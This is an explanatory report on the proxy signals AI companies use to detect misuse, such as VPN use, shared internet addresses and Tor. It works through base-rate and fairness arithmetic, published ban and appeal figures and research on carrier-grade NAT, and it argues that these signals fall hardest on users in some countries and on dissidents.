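# Crude proxy signals in AI misuse detection and who they burden

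## How AI companies look for misuse, and how a proxy signal misfires

Misuse detection is the set of automated and human checks an AI company uses to find users who break its rules or try to cause harm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both look for people who attack computer networks, seek help with weapons, run covert influence campaigns, commit fraud or copy a model by harvesting its answers. Some of this misuse is obvious from the text of a request, but much of it is not. For example, a request to find a flaw in software reads the same whether the sender wants to fix the flaw or exploit it.

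Because nobody can observe intent directly, companies also rely on proxy signals, which are observable traits that go along with abuse but are not themselves abuse. One example is VPN use. A VPN sends a user's traffic through its own servers, which hides the user's IP address and location from websites. People with something to hide use VPNs, but so do employees whose firms require them, travellers on hotel networks, and residents of countries whose governments block foreign websites. Whether the signal is worth using depends on the relative sizes of these groups and on what the company does to accounts that show it.

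### From sign-up to appeal

AI companies start checking users before they type anything. The companies offer their services in a fixed list of countries, and a new visitor's network address shows roughly where the visitor is. Anthropic's help page about bans lists creating an account from an unsupported location (a place where it does not offer the service) as a separate ground for a ban, alongside breaches of its terms and repeated violations of its usage policy. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) also mentions defences against fraudulent account creation but does not describe them.

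After sign-up, each visit can reveal more technical traits, such as the device's time zone or the browser's language. None of these concerns what the user asks for. Companies seldom name the traits they weigh. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions "a range of account trust signals" without listing them. A published list would help people evade detection, but secrecy leaves wrongly flagged users guessing why they were flagged and keeps outsiders from checking whether a trait deserved any weight.

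The next layer checks content using classifiers, which are smaller automated models that label a request or answer as allowed or not allowed. Anthropic builds its classifiers from versions of Claude and can run several at once, each checking for one kind of harm. On Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, they check every request and everything else the model reads, including files, search results, stored memory, and material from connected apps. A user can therefore trigger a classifier with text that somebody else wrote.

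Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage system. The first stage screens all traffic with a check on the model's internal activity that takes very little compute. If it flags an exchange as suspicious, a stronger classifier evaluates the question and answer together and makes the final decision. The first stage can raise many false alarms because each one leads only to a closer check, which the user never notices. A crude signal does much less damage there than it would if it triggered a refusal on its own.

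Some abuse shows only across many requests, so companies also review whole accounts. Anthropic compares spikes in an account's activity with typical usage and checks its own records against outside reports of threats. For the feature that lets Claude operate a computer, a model summarises each user's activity, and human reviewers check worrying cases before Anthropic acts. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists broadly similar methods: classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists, matching of files against known illegal material, user reports and human review. OpenAI also said in its EU report for 2024 that human investigators actively search for activity that could aid fraud.

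Responses to a flag vary widely. At the mild end, Anthropic can give the model extra instructions when a classifier marks a request as possible spam or malware. A stronger response is a fallback, in which the company sends the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. On Opus 5, a request that looks like offensive security work may go to the older Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the original request can trigger the fallback again if it is still in the conversation. Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning are refused outright to guard against distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another.

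Anthropic charges users for some requests that it blocks before the model produces any output. These are the requests blocked by its classifiers for biology, distillation and the development of frontier language models. Anthropic says that charging disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards and that, as of September 2026, false alarms are rarest in these categories. Blocks in other categories at that stage are free, which implies that the cybersecurity classifiers raise false alarms more often. Anthropic's help page compares the categories but doesn't give their false alarm rates.

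Anthropic next issues warnings. For business customers who connect their own software to Claude, it bases these on thresholds across the customer's whole account. It can also put an entire organisation on hold for unusual activity, including members whose own accounts are in good standing.

Companies may check a user's identity as a step between a warning and a ban. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* asks individuals for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, both collected by an outside firm, Persona. Scans and digital IDs are not accepted. A company spokesperson said the check applies to a small number of cases where activity points to possible fraud or abuse (Business Today, 2026), but Anthropic's help page also mentions "routine platform integrity checks." OpenAI also occasionally asks for government ID to confirm eligibility and makes no exceptions, according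 to its page *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*

AI companies ban accounts as a last resort, and banned users can then appeal. Anthropic's appeal form requires users to log in with the banned account, and the company currently warns of slow replies. OpenAI takes appeals by email or through its support channel. It says it "may" tell users the reasons for its decision, and it reserves the right to act against people who misuse the complaints process.

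### A worked example

How well these checks work depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of all accounts or requests that are actually abusive. A false positive is a legitimate user or request that a check flags as abusive, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate users or requests that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged users or requests that are actually abusive. The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse, but when abuse is rare, a check can have a low false positive rate and still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags.

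In an invented example, a service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are abusive, and half of the abusers use a VPN. Of the 999,000 legitimate users, 20,000 live in places where people need a VPN for ordinary internet access, and 70% of them use one. Only 1% of the other 979,000 do. The company flags every account that connects through a VPN.

| Group | Accounts | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
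| Abusive accounts | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| Legitimate, in places where people need a VPN | 20,000 | 14,000 | 70% |
| Legitimate, elsewhere | 979,000 | 9,790 | 1% |
| All accounts | 1,000,000 | 24,290 | 2.4% |

The flag catches 500 abusers and 23,790 legitimate users. Precision is 500 out of 24,290, or about 2%. The false positive rate is 23,790 out of 999,000, or about 2.4%, but about 59% of the false flags (14,000 of 23,790) fall on just 2% of the legitimate users. A legitimate user in that group is 70 times as likely to be flagged as one outside it.

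The flag is still quite good for deciding which accounts to investigate first. An account with a VPN is about twenty times as likely to be abusive as an account picked at random, and investigators who start with the flagged accounts can find half of all abusers by examining 2.4% of users. The signal is also easy to collect and is available before an account has sent a single request. But it is a terrible reason to ban an account, because almost 48 innocent people would lose their accounts for every abuser removed.

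A second check reduces the number of wrongful bans more than it changes who receives them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that reviewers examine all the flagged accounts and confirm 90% of the abusers and 1% of the innocent users. The company then bans 450 abusers and about 238 legitimate users, and precision rises from 2% to roughly 65%. But if the reviewers err equally often on everyone, 59% of the wrongful bans still fall on the same 2% of users. To change that share, the second check would have to use evidence that is not correlated with VPN use.

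The flag is also much less useful in some places than in others. Suppose abuse is equally common everywhere, so 20 of the 1,000 abusers live where people need a VPN, and all 20 use one. In those places the flag marks 20 abusers and 14,000 innocent users, or about one abuser in 700 flagged accounts, which is hardly better than picking at random. Elsewhere it marks 480 abusers and 9,790 innocent users, or about one in 21. Dropping the flag in the places where people need a VPN would let 20 abusers through and spare 14,000 innocent users. But a VPN hides where its user lives, so the company would need other evidence of location, such as a payment card or phone number, to know whom to spare.

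Abusers can adapt too, often more easily than innocent users can. If half of the 500 flagged abusers find another way to connect, but the 14,000 users who need a VPN to get online cannot, the number of false flags stays the same and precision drops to about 1%.

The rarity of misuse causes the same difficulty for even very accurate classifiers that read content. Anthropic reports that its first generation of Constitutional Classifiers, which guard mainly against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. The newer system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, or one in 2,000, during a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. If one query in 100,000 were dangerous and the system caught every one of them, about 98% of the queries it refused would still be harmless. The published rate is also an average over all users, which can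 hide a much higher rate in one group, as the 2.4% average in the VPN example hid a group with a rate of 70%.

### Why equal treatment has more than one meaning

An obvious remedy is to demand that a check work equally well for every group. The demand turns out to be ambiguous, and one line of algebra shows why:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR

Here p is the base rate, FPR is the false positive rate, PPV is the positive predictive value (also called precision), and TPR is the true positive rate, the share of abusers that the check flags. Among N accounts, the check flags TPR × p × N abusers and FPR × (1−p) × N innocent users. Dividing the second number by the first gives the ratio of false flags to true ones, which is also (1−PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for FPR gives the identity above. For the VPN flag, FPR is 0.001/0.999 × 23,790/500 × 0.5, or about 2.4%,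 as before.

A company could require equal precision and an equal true positive rate in two regions, say 50% for both measures. If 1% of accounts in the first region are abusive, the identity gives a false positive rate of about 0.5% there. If 0.1% are abusive in the second, the rate is about 0.05%. A flag is then equally likely to be correct in either region, but an innocent user in the first is ten times as likely to be flagged. The company could instead equalise the error rates, with a false positive rate of 0.5% and a true positive rate of 50% in both regions. About 50% of flags would then be correct in the first region, but only about 9% in the second. When abuse rates differ, precision and both error rates can be equal across regions only in special cases, such as when the check never flags an innocent user.

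The identity comes from *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), which examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labeled high-risk. The tool's maker replied that the high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Using records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, Chouldechova showed that both sides were right about the numbers. The recorded rate of reoffending was 51% among black defendants and 39% among white ones, so a tool with equal precision had to have unequal error rates. With those two rates and everything else equal, the identity gives a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants.

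Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores from 0 to 1. They required that a score mean the same probability in every group, that innocent people get the same average score in every group, and that the same be true of guilty people. All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate. Meeting them approximately still requires approximately perfect prediction or approximately equal base rates. The result holds even though their scoring rule does not use a person's group, only their other features. An AI company that keeps no record of nationality can still run a check that mainly affects people of one nationality.

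These theorems limit what a company can achieve after it has found better evidence, but they do not excuse the harm from using poor evidence such as the VPN flag. In the version of the example where abuse was equally common everywhere, the theorems did not rule out equal treatment, yet the false positive rates were still 70% and 1%. The gap arose because VPN use means different things in different countries.

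The base rates are also uncertain, because a company knows only about the abuse it has found, and it finds more where it looks harder. If a proxy signal sends investigators mainly to one region, they will confirm more abuse there, and the higher count will seem to justify the signal.

### Published bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes totals for bans and appeals every six months. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists about 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans for July to December 2025. Its July update lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, almost eight times as many, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans. Earlier totals come from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and *Platform Security* (2025). The percentages in the table are calculated from the rounded counts.

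| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals as share of bans | Overturned as share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

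The overturned bans in the last column are weak evidence of precision, meaning how many of the bans were deserved, because more than 96% of the bans in the latest period drew no appeal. Some of the users who did not appeal were abusers who opened another account, and a business that runs thousands of automated accounts has no reason to contest each loss. Others may have been innocent people who could not log in, did not follow the instructions or went to a competitor. The column also does not give the false positive rate, which is the share of all legitimate accounts that were banned, because Anthropic does not publish the number of legitimate accounts.

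Because most banned users did not appeal, the number of wrongful bans is uncertain. If every ban without an appeal was correct, Anthropic wrongly banned about 42,000 accounts in the first half of 2026, or 0.4% of all bans. If those bans were wrong as often as the contested ones, the figure would be about 1.2 million. The true number could be higher still, because a failed appeal does not prove guilt when the company reviews its own decision, perhaps using the same signals that led to it. The share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled, from 3.3% to 10.6%, but this rise is also hard to interpret. It could reflect more mistaken bans, more generous reviewers, or a larger share of innocent people among those who appealed.

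The ban totals also combine different grounds. In August 2025 Anthropic described the bans as enforcement of its usage policy. By January 2026 the description also covered its consumer and commercial terms and its policy on supported regions. The totals do not separate these grounds, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 11.4 million bans were related to harm and how many to location. A harmless user who signed up from an unsupported region has broken a rule, so an appeal reviewer who upholds the ban has made no error by the company's standard. That user still matters a good deal to the question of whom crude signals burden. The counts also exclude fallbacks, refusals and identity checks.

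An outside reviewer would give better evidence. The EU has such reviewers for social media. One is Appeals Centre Europe, which accepts disputes over suspended accounts, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, but no AI chatbots.

### Errors by country and language

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI breaks down wrongful flags or bans by country or language on its main transparency page. Anthropic's totals are worldwide. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* has counts of government requests and child-safety reports, but no totals for bans or appeals. The European Commission's list includes Google reports for Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but none for the Gemini chatbot.

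European law comes closest to requiring such figures. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online services, every covered provider must report the accuracy and error rate of its automated moderation at least once a year, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Anthropic and OpenAI both file data in the EU's standard spreadsheets, but the filings give little information about who is affected by errors in misuse detection. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the Claude.ai features that fall under the law. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* mentions a breakdown by member state for certain figures, such as orders from national authorities, but OpenAI received no orders to act against illegal content that year. OpenAI also counts a warning as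 a suspension and can record several actions for one piece of content, so the number of entries is not the number of people affected.

The law is stricter with the largest services. Article 42, reproduced in Prighter's *Transparency reporting obligations*, requires very large online platforms to report accuracy for each official language of the member states. But that paragraph does not name very large search engines, and *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the Commission put ChatGPT in that class on August 31, 2026, making it the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation. OpenAI has four months from that date to comply, and its first report under the stricter regime is due by the end of February 2027. It could publish accuracy by language voluntarily, but a table of the EU's official languages would still leave out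 Persian, Russian and Chinese.

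## Shared internet addresses, VPNs and Tor

AI companies publish little about wrongful flags by country, so the best evidence on which users crude signals affect comes from researchers who measure the internet. The signal they have studied most is the IP address, the number a website sees when a device connects. Every visitor shows one because the website needs somewhere to send its reply, and a company can check it before it knows anything else about the visitor. But an address identifies a connection rather than a person, and thousands of strangers may share that connection.

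### How an address gets a bad reputation

An internet address usually gets a bad reputation from abuse that has nothing to do with AI. Someone uses it to send spam, guess passwords or scan for weak servers, and a security company records it. *Do You See What I See?* (Khattak, Fifield and colleagues, 2016) describes how this worked at Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic between many websites and their visitors. Cloudflare scored each address by how much malicious traffic it had seen from there, and applied that score to anyone who later connected from the same address. A visitor with a poor score could face a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop automated visitors) or be refused access.

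Many websites buy protection from the same few companies or use the same blocklists, so abuse on one site can get an innocent person who shares the abuser's address blocked from another. The address's score improves only after the abuse has stopped for a while, and the innocent user can do little to speed this up.

All this works tolerably well if one address means one household. It works badly when many people share an address, as some simple arithmetic shows. Suppose that a share p of all users are abusive, that they are scattered at random, and that a security company blocks every address on which it finds an abuser. An innocent person who shares an address with n − 1 others then loses access with probability

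1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)

If one user in 1,000 is abusive, an innocent person with their own address has no risk of losing access. Someone who shares with 99 others has about a 9% chance of losing it, and someone who shares with 999 others has a 63% chance. At that size, the rule cuts off about 630 innocent people for every abuser. Real systems are less strict, because they weigh how much abuse comes from an address and not just whether there is any. But the more people share an address, the more likely each of them still is to lose access because of somebody else's behaviour.

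### Sharing by choice and sharing by default

Some people choose to share an address by using a VPN or Tor. A VPN company sends many customers' traffic through the same servers. Tor, a free anonymity network run by volunteers, passes each connection through three relays, and the website receives only the address of the last one, called the exit node. Tor must publish a list of its relays so that its software can find them, so a website can easily block them all.

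Far more people share an address because their internet provider set it up that way. Under carrier-grade NAT (CGNAT), a provider puts hundreds or thousands of subscribers behind one public address, normally without their knowledge. A home router does the same for the devices in one house, and CGNAT adds a second layer for whole neighbourhoods or mobile networks.

Providers do this because addresses ran out. IPv4, the older and still common system, allows only about 4.3 billion. Registries handed out the largest blocks decades ago, mostly to organisations in North America and Europe, and had run out by the early 2010s. Countries that came online later got fewer addresses for larger populations. The newer system, IPv6, has more than enough addresses, but much of the internet has been slow to adopt it.

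A VPN user can switch the VPN off, although for some people that is dangerous or pointless, as discussed below. A CGNAT subscriber has no equivalent option, but could change provider if they knew what the problem was and another provider did things differently.

### Who is behind the shared addresses

In October 2025, *One IP address, many users*, by the Cloudflare researchers Giotsas and Fayed, reported an attempt to find CGNAT addresses across the internet and see how websites treat them. A web request doesn't show whether it passed through CGNAT, so the researchers first collected known examples. More than 9,000 measurement devices around the world each traced the route to its own public address. If the route included an address in the range reserved for CGNAT, that was strong evidence that the provider used it. The researchers also searched public registration records and address names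 for words such as "cgnat". To find VPNs and proxy servers (computers that relay someone's traffic, so that a website sees the relay's address), they used public directories and subscribed to VPNs.

This gave them 215,770 CGNAT addresses, 179,448 VPN and proxy-server addresses, and 878,560 addresses with a single subscriber, according to the slides for *An Internet-wide view of large-scale IP Sharing*, a related talk by Giotsas, Fayed and colleagues.

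They then trained a classifier on a 1% sample of Cloudflare's request logs. It relied mainly on how varied the requests were, because a thousand households use many different browsers and visit many different websites, while a single scanning program sends requests that all look alike, even if it sends a huge number. The classifier measured this variety for each address and for the surrounding block of 256 addresses. The block measurements mattered most, because providers set aside whole blocks for CGNAT while VPN addresses are more scattered. The classifier labelled 98% of addresses correctly on blocks held back from training, and 96% on separate data from a mobile provider and a list of proxy servers. Most of its mistakes were labelling VPN or proxy-server addresses as CGNAT.

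With the labels in hand, the researchers compared CGNAT addresses with the rest.

| Measure | CGNAT addresses | Other addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of requests that looked automated | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| Mean share of requests that looked automated | 7% | 13.1% |
| Requests sent, relative to unshared addresses | 16 times | 1 |
| Frequency of rate limiting | 3 times | 1 |

The median share of requests that looked automated is nearly the same for CGNAT and unshared addresses, which suggests that CGNAT users behave no better than everyone else. The mean is higher for unshared addresses because some of them send only automated requests, while on a shared address the neighbours' traffic dilutes one household's script. Blocking CGNAT addresses is still a poor choice. On most of them, fewer than 15% of requests looked automated, so a block would mainly stop people.

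The last row is the most quoted result and needs the most careful reading. A rate limit caps the number of requests that a website accepts from one address in a given time. Cloudflare's customers set these limits for their own sites, and the limits caught CGNAT addresses three times as often as others. But an address that sends 16 times as many requests will reach any fixed limit sooner, even if nobody suspects it of anything. If the limit is 100 requests a minute, a thousand people sharing an address will exceed it by each sending one request every five minutes, which adds up to 200 a minute, while a single script sending 90 a minute stays under it.

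It is also unclear whether the threefold figure counts addresses or requests. If it counts addresses, as the wording of the slides suggests, a request from a CGNAT address triggers a limit only about a fifth as often as a request from elsewhere (3 divided by 16). If it counts requests, each request from a CGNAT user is three times as likely to fail. Giotsas and Fayed do not compare shared and unshared addresses with equal traffic, so they cannot show that websites treat CGNAT users worse than equally busy visitors. Either way, someone who sends a single request and gets an error because 999 strangers were using the same address has lost access through no fault of their own.

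The result covers websites in general, so it does not show how often ChatGPT or Claude turns away CGNAT users. An AI service that sets its limits by account would avoid most of the problem. The bias came from counting requests by address, and Cloudflare's own bot detection, which scores each request on many features, did not show the same bias.

Brazil, India and the United States have the most CGNAT addresses, but the share of a country's addresses that use CGNAT is highest in Africa and in Central and South-East Asia. African providers also put more devices behind each CGNAT address.

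A second team found much the same geography using different data and a different method. In *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026) used the logs of a large content delivery network, a company that serves websites from computers near the visitor. Their method requires only hourly request counts. One household's traffic comes in bursts, but the traffic of a hundred households averages out into a smooth daily wave. They broke each address's traffic over three weekdays into waves of different lengths, and called an address "massively shared" if the strongest wave lasted 24 hours and the three strongest together explained more than 70% of the variation. In tests, they had to combine the traffic of 45 to 160 ordinary subscribers to meet both criteria.

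In July 2025, 1.6% of active IPv4 addresses counted as massively shared, and they sent 41% of all IPv4 requests. Their share of requests was 29% in Europe and 32% in North America, but more than half in Africa and Asia. It was 83% in Nigeria and 92% in Ethiopia, mostly from mobile networks. Worldwide, the share rose from 36% in January 2024 to 45% in October 2025. Many Africans cannot yet avoid shared addresses by using IPv6, because less than a fifth of the continent's massively shared traffic came from connections that could also use it.

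Internet providers accounted for 82% of the massively shared traffic, and much of the rest came from cloud companies, where VPNs and corporate security gateways run, so not all of this is CGNAT. Even so, if an AI company treated busy shared addresses as suspicious, the rule would affect a minority of connections in Germany and nearly all IPv4 connections in Ethiopia.

### How websites have treated Tor users

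Tor is a useful test case because researchers can request the same page with and without it. Over five days in August 2015, Khattak and colleagues fetched the home pages of the 1,000 most popular websites directly and through each of the roughly 900 available exit nodes. Through the average exit node, 3.67% of the sites returned an error or a block page, compared with 0.32% for direct visits. No site refused every exit node. About 16 refused more than 60% of them, and over 700 refused none.

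The researchers also tested whether websites were refusing Tor itself or reacting to abuse. A website that works from a list of Tor addresses should refuse old and new exit nodes alike. One that reacts to abuse should mostly refuse nodes that have run for a long time or carry many users, because an abuser is more likely to have used them. Across all the sites together, neither age nor traffic had a significant effect. But on three sites examined individually, the odds of a refusal rose by 0.2% to 0.4% for each day of a node's age, which compounds to roughly two to four times the odds after a year. Two of those sites used Cloudflare, and neither refused any node younger than about 30 days. This pattern suggests that nodes built up a bad reputation over time, though outsiders can't observe that directly.

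Older records showed a similar pattern. Volunteers for a censorship-monitoring project had made 1.7 million usable pairs of requests, one through Tor and one without. In 6.8% of the pairs, the Tor request failed while the direct one succeeded, and the reverse happened in 1.8%. Cloudflare's block pages made up more than a third of the Tor failures. In a separate scan of the whole IPv4 internet, at least 1.3 million addresses that otherwise accepted web connections refused them from Tor.

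These figures underestimate what Tor users faced, because most tests covered only home pages. For example, Google's home page opened through every exit node, but Google refused searches from 23% to 40% of them, depending on the day. The figures are also a decade old, and the web has changed a lot since.

More recent evidence is more detailed but comes from a much smaller study. In *ReporTor* (2026), Micallef, Cartier and colleagues built a plugin that lets Tor users report problems anonymously. The only participants were the five authors, who used Tor Browser as their main browser throughout November 2022. They filed 119 reports about 84 web addresses. In 61% of the reports, they could not open the page or service they wanted; 18% mentioned CAPTCHAs and 17% mentioned broken content. One author later tried to reproduce each problem and could reproduce about half of them exactly. Some sites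 refused Tor outright, often through a setting in a security product that the site's owner may not have known about. Others responded according to the exit node's reputation, so reconnecting through a different node sometimes helped.

The study tested the plugin, so it cannot show how often Tor users in general run into trouble, but it does show how hard it is for them to find the cause. Several pages that looked broken were blocking some of the content because the request came from Tor.

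### What happens at ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok

Nobody has run a comparable test on the main AI services. Of the companies that run them, OpenAI has said the most. Its help page *Why am I getting "Sorry, you have been blocked" Error?* explains that Cloudflare may block visitors to OpenAI's services for using a VPN or connecting from an address in a "high-risk area". It advises users to turn the VPN off, connect from a lower-risk place or wait.

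OpenAI confirms that address reputation can keep people out of ChatGPT. The second reason is more troubling because it affects people who are hiding nothing. OpenAI does not name the areas. It also acknowledges that location checks go wrong, and that people in supported countries sometimes get an unsupported-country error, for example after they come home from a trip.

Reports about Tor come from a few users. In *ChatGPT: Route Error (500)*, a thread on the Tor Project's forum, someone who had long used ChatGPT through Tor reported an error when they restarted their laptop and had to log in again. Another user got the same error. A server error can come from a software fault as easily as from a deliberate block, so the thread is weak evidence about whether ChatGPT blocks Tor.

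The case of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, looks more like a block. In another thread, *Message on a website*, a user who tried to open Grok through Tor got a message that the service was not available in their region. The message didn't help, because Tor hid the user's real region from Grok. Someone else tested this and found that almost all exit nodes seemed to get the same message.

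Claude shows a similar message, *App unavailable*, to visitors from places where Anthropic does not offer it. It does not seem to block every VPN, however. A Gizmodo reviewer testing VPNs for a buying guide found that Claude loaded normally through one commercial server in Japan. Users who get in through a VPN may still be banned later. *ChatGPT is deactivating accounts without warning, even $200 Pro subscribers* (2026), from the VPN news site VPNLab, cites a report by the Russian outlet Kod.ru that in October 2026 Anthropic banned users from Russia and Hong Kong who had reached Claude through a VPN. The report is second-hand, and the users' location alone would have been enough for a ban under Anthropic's rules.

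The closest evidence for Gemini comes from Google's other products. Besides the old finding about searches, Micallef and colleagues encountered Google's "unusual traffic" warning often enough in 2022 to give it its own category in their plugin. It is unclear whether Gemini applies the same checks.

### The ChatGPT deactivations of November 2026

On November 7, 2026, ChatGPT users began reporting that OpenAI had closed their accounts without warning. Some paid $200 a month for the Pro plan, and several lost access to years of saved chats and notes.

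The case that drew the most attention involved a VPN. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported in *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026) that a Pro subscriber wrote on OpenAI's developer forum that they had received no notice of their account's closure and saw only an error code when they logged in. The user belonged to an OpenAI access programme for cybersecurity specialists and protected the account with a physical security key. They suspected that OpenAI had reacted to their VPN, which they had recently used with servers in several parts of the world. OpenAI Support replied that it did not handle appeals in public, and it did not explain the closure.

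The VPN explanation is therefore one user's guess, and other complaints raise different problems. A second Pro subscriber said that OpenAI had linked their account to one it had closed earlier, but that they had never had another account. OpenAI rejected their appeal after about an hour. A third user, who said they had paid for about four years, had two appeals rejected, the second in about a minute, which they wrote was "too fast for anyone to have read it."

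The Chinese portal Sina (新浪网) gave a longer list of the accounts that the closures seemed to affect most in *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026): subscriptions bought in low-price countries, accounts registered in bulk, accounts that shared a payment card or device, and accounts suspected of distillation or of reselling access. Unnamed industry sources also said that a few days earlier OpenAI had limited how many paid accounts could run on one device. If that is right, shared devices and cards may explain more of the closures than VPNs do. But Sina's list draws on user reports, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) describes such reports as unverified.

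A VPN could also have contributed without being the official reason. OpenAI's grounds for closing or suspending accounts include account sharing, signs of a break-in, and attempts to get around access restrictions. A VPN user who appears to be in Japan in the morning and Germany at lunchtime looks a lot like two people sharing a password, or someone using a stolen one. A check for any of these problems would catch some VPN users even if OpenAI didn't intend to target them.

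National Business Daily (每经网) reported in *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026) that, as of November 8, OpenAI had not explained the closures or published a total. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the closures were mistakes, or whether they were all part of one operation.

There had been a similar wave of complaints at the end of June, according to VPNLab, and one affected user later got an account back with an apology. On July 3 OpenAI closed the account of another Pro subscriber, who wrote *Pro Subscriber — Appeal Rejected, Requesting Human Review* and suspected that a VPN used for work was the cause. Nothing confirms this suspicion either. In an undated forum post titled *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a user described a mass ban that had mostly hit people by mistake and that OpenAI had promised to put right. By this account, OpenAI restored the accounts of people who had waited, but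 those who had appealed at once and lost were stuck because support could not override a rejected appeal. These posts suggest that quick appeals offer little protection against an automated mistake, especially if the appeal relies on the same signals as the ban.

### Why journalists, sources and dissidents hide their address

Most people who hide their internet address do so for convenience or out of preference, but some do so for safety. Micallef and colleagues note that Tor is very important to journalists, whistleblowers and civil rights activists, and Khattak and colleagues add that such networks are often the only way to read or spread censored material safely.

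An internet address is dangerous because other people can connect it to a name. The internet provider knows which subscriber was using it at a given time, and police or an intelligence service may be able to force the provider to reveal this. An office's internet address identifies the employer. Encryption hides what a person types into ChatGPT from the local network's operator, but the operator can still see that the person connected to ChatGPT, and when.

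A civil servant who wants to expose wrongdoing might ask a chatbot how the whistleblower law works. If they ask on the office network, their employer can see the visit. If they ask at home, the AI company's records will contain their home internet address, which a court order, a dishonest employee or a data breach could expose. A reporter who uploads a leaked document for translation has the same problem, and their location or travel may also point to the source.

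VPNs and Tor protect against this differently. A VPN hides the user's address from the website and the website from the local network, but the VPN company can see both, so the user has to trust it. Tor splits this information among three relays, so no single relay has both. Someone who fears a government may therefore need Tor, and advice to use an ordinary VPN instead does not always help.

OpenAI's advice to turn the VPN off is sensible for a traveller in a hotel, but a dissident who follows it loses protection permanently, because a single login without the VPN records their real IP address next to an account that may hold months of conversations. They may then lose their job or their freedom, or expose somebody else, which is far worse than losing the use of a chatbot by keeping the VPN on.

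Hiding an internet address protects users less on an AI service than on a news site, though. Users usually need an account, which may be linked to a phone number or payment card, and their conversations can reveal who they are. A Tor user who pays with their own credit card has hidden their location from OpenAI but not their name. Identity checks, which a later section covers, would remove most of the remaining anonymity.

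People in such danger are surely a small minority of those who hide their address. Many Tor users mainly want to get around censorship, according to Khattak and colleagues, and earlier research cited by Micallef and colleagues found that Tor users and other people visit similar websites. So a company that wants to protect dissidents cannot simply look for them, because Tor is designed to make them blend in with its other users.

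### People who need a VPN to connect at all

*A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) describes Tor and VPNs as widely used tools for getting around censorship, and governments have responded by blocking the tools too. In December 2021, for example, Russia blocked the Tor Project's website (Fortune, 2021).

A government may block an AI service, and the company may refuse to serve that country. Both apply in China. Voidly's *AI Services Censorship Report* (2026) found that every test of ChatGPT and Gemini from inside China failed during two weeks of April 2026, although there were only 12 to 14 tests per address. Claude's website responded to all 14 tests. Voidly later clarified that this did not mean people in China could use Claude, because the responses came from computers at the edge of Claude's network and Anthropic does not offer the service there.

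Voidly, which also makes a VPN, reports "interference" with AI services in many other countries, but these reports deserve less weight. In Russia, between 3.8% and 8.1% of tests failed, and Voidly uses the same label for the United States, Britain and Germany. Some of those failures are probably ordinary network problems.

A VPN can get around both a government's block and a company's regional restrictions, so a company that sees a VPN address can't tell which one the user was avoiding. The most sympathetic case is a person in a supported country whose government blocks the service. They break no regional rule by using a VPN, and flagging them would punish them for their government's censorship. But such people may be fairly rare among ChatGPT users. Of the 74 countries in Voidly's data, only China blocked ChatGPT completely, and OpenAI does not support China, so people who use ChatGPT from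 there are breaking OpenAI's terms even if they have good reasons.

In an older forum thread, *Sorry, you have been blocked*, several people complained to OpenAI that they could not reach ChatGPT without a VPN and that OpenAI's site had blocked them when they used one. They did not say where they lived, so it's unclear whether they were entitled to use the service.

### The case for checking addresses

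Companies have good reasons to distrust these networks. Many firms have reported large numbers of attacks through Tor, according to Micallef and colleagues. Cloudflare told its customers years ago that it did not target Tor users, but that "spammers, distributors of malware, attackers" had given Tor's exit nodes a bad reputation. Giotsas and colleagues want websites to stop punishing CGNAT users, but they say in the same slides that people often abuse VPNs and proxy servers.

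A website attacked through a Tor exit node may be unable to tell the attacker from a dissident, because both arrive from the same address and Tor Browser is designed to make its users look alike. Blocking the address stops the attack immediately. For a small website with few Tor visitors, that can be reasonable even though it is unfair to some of them.

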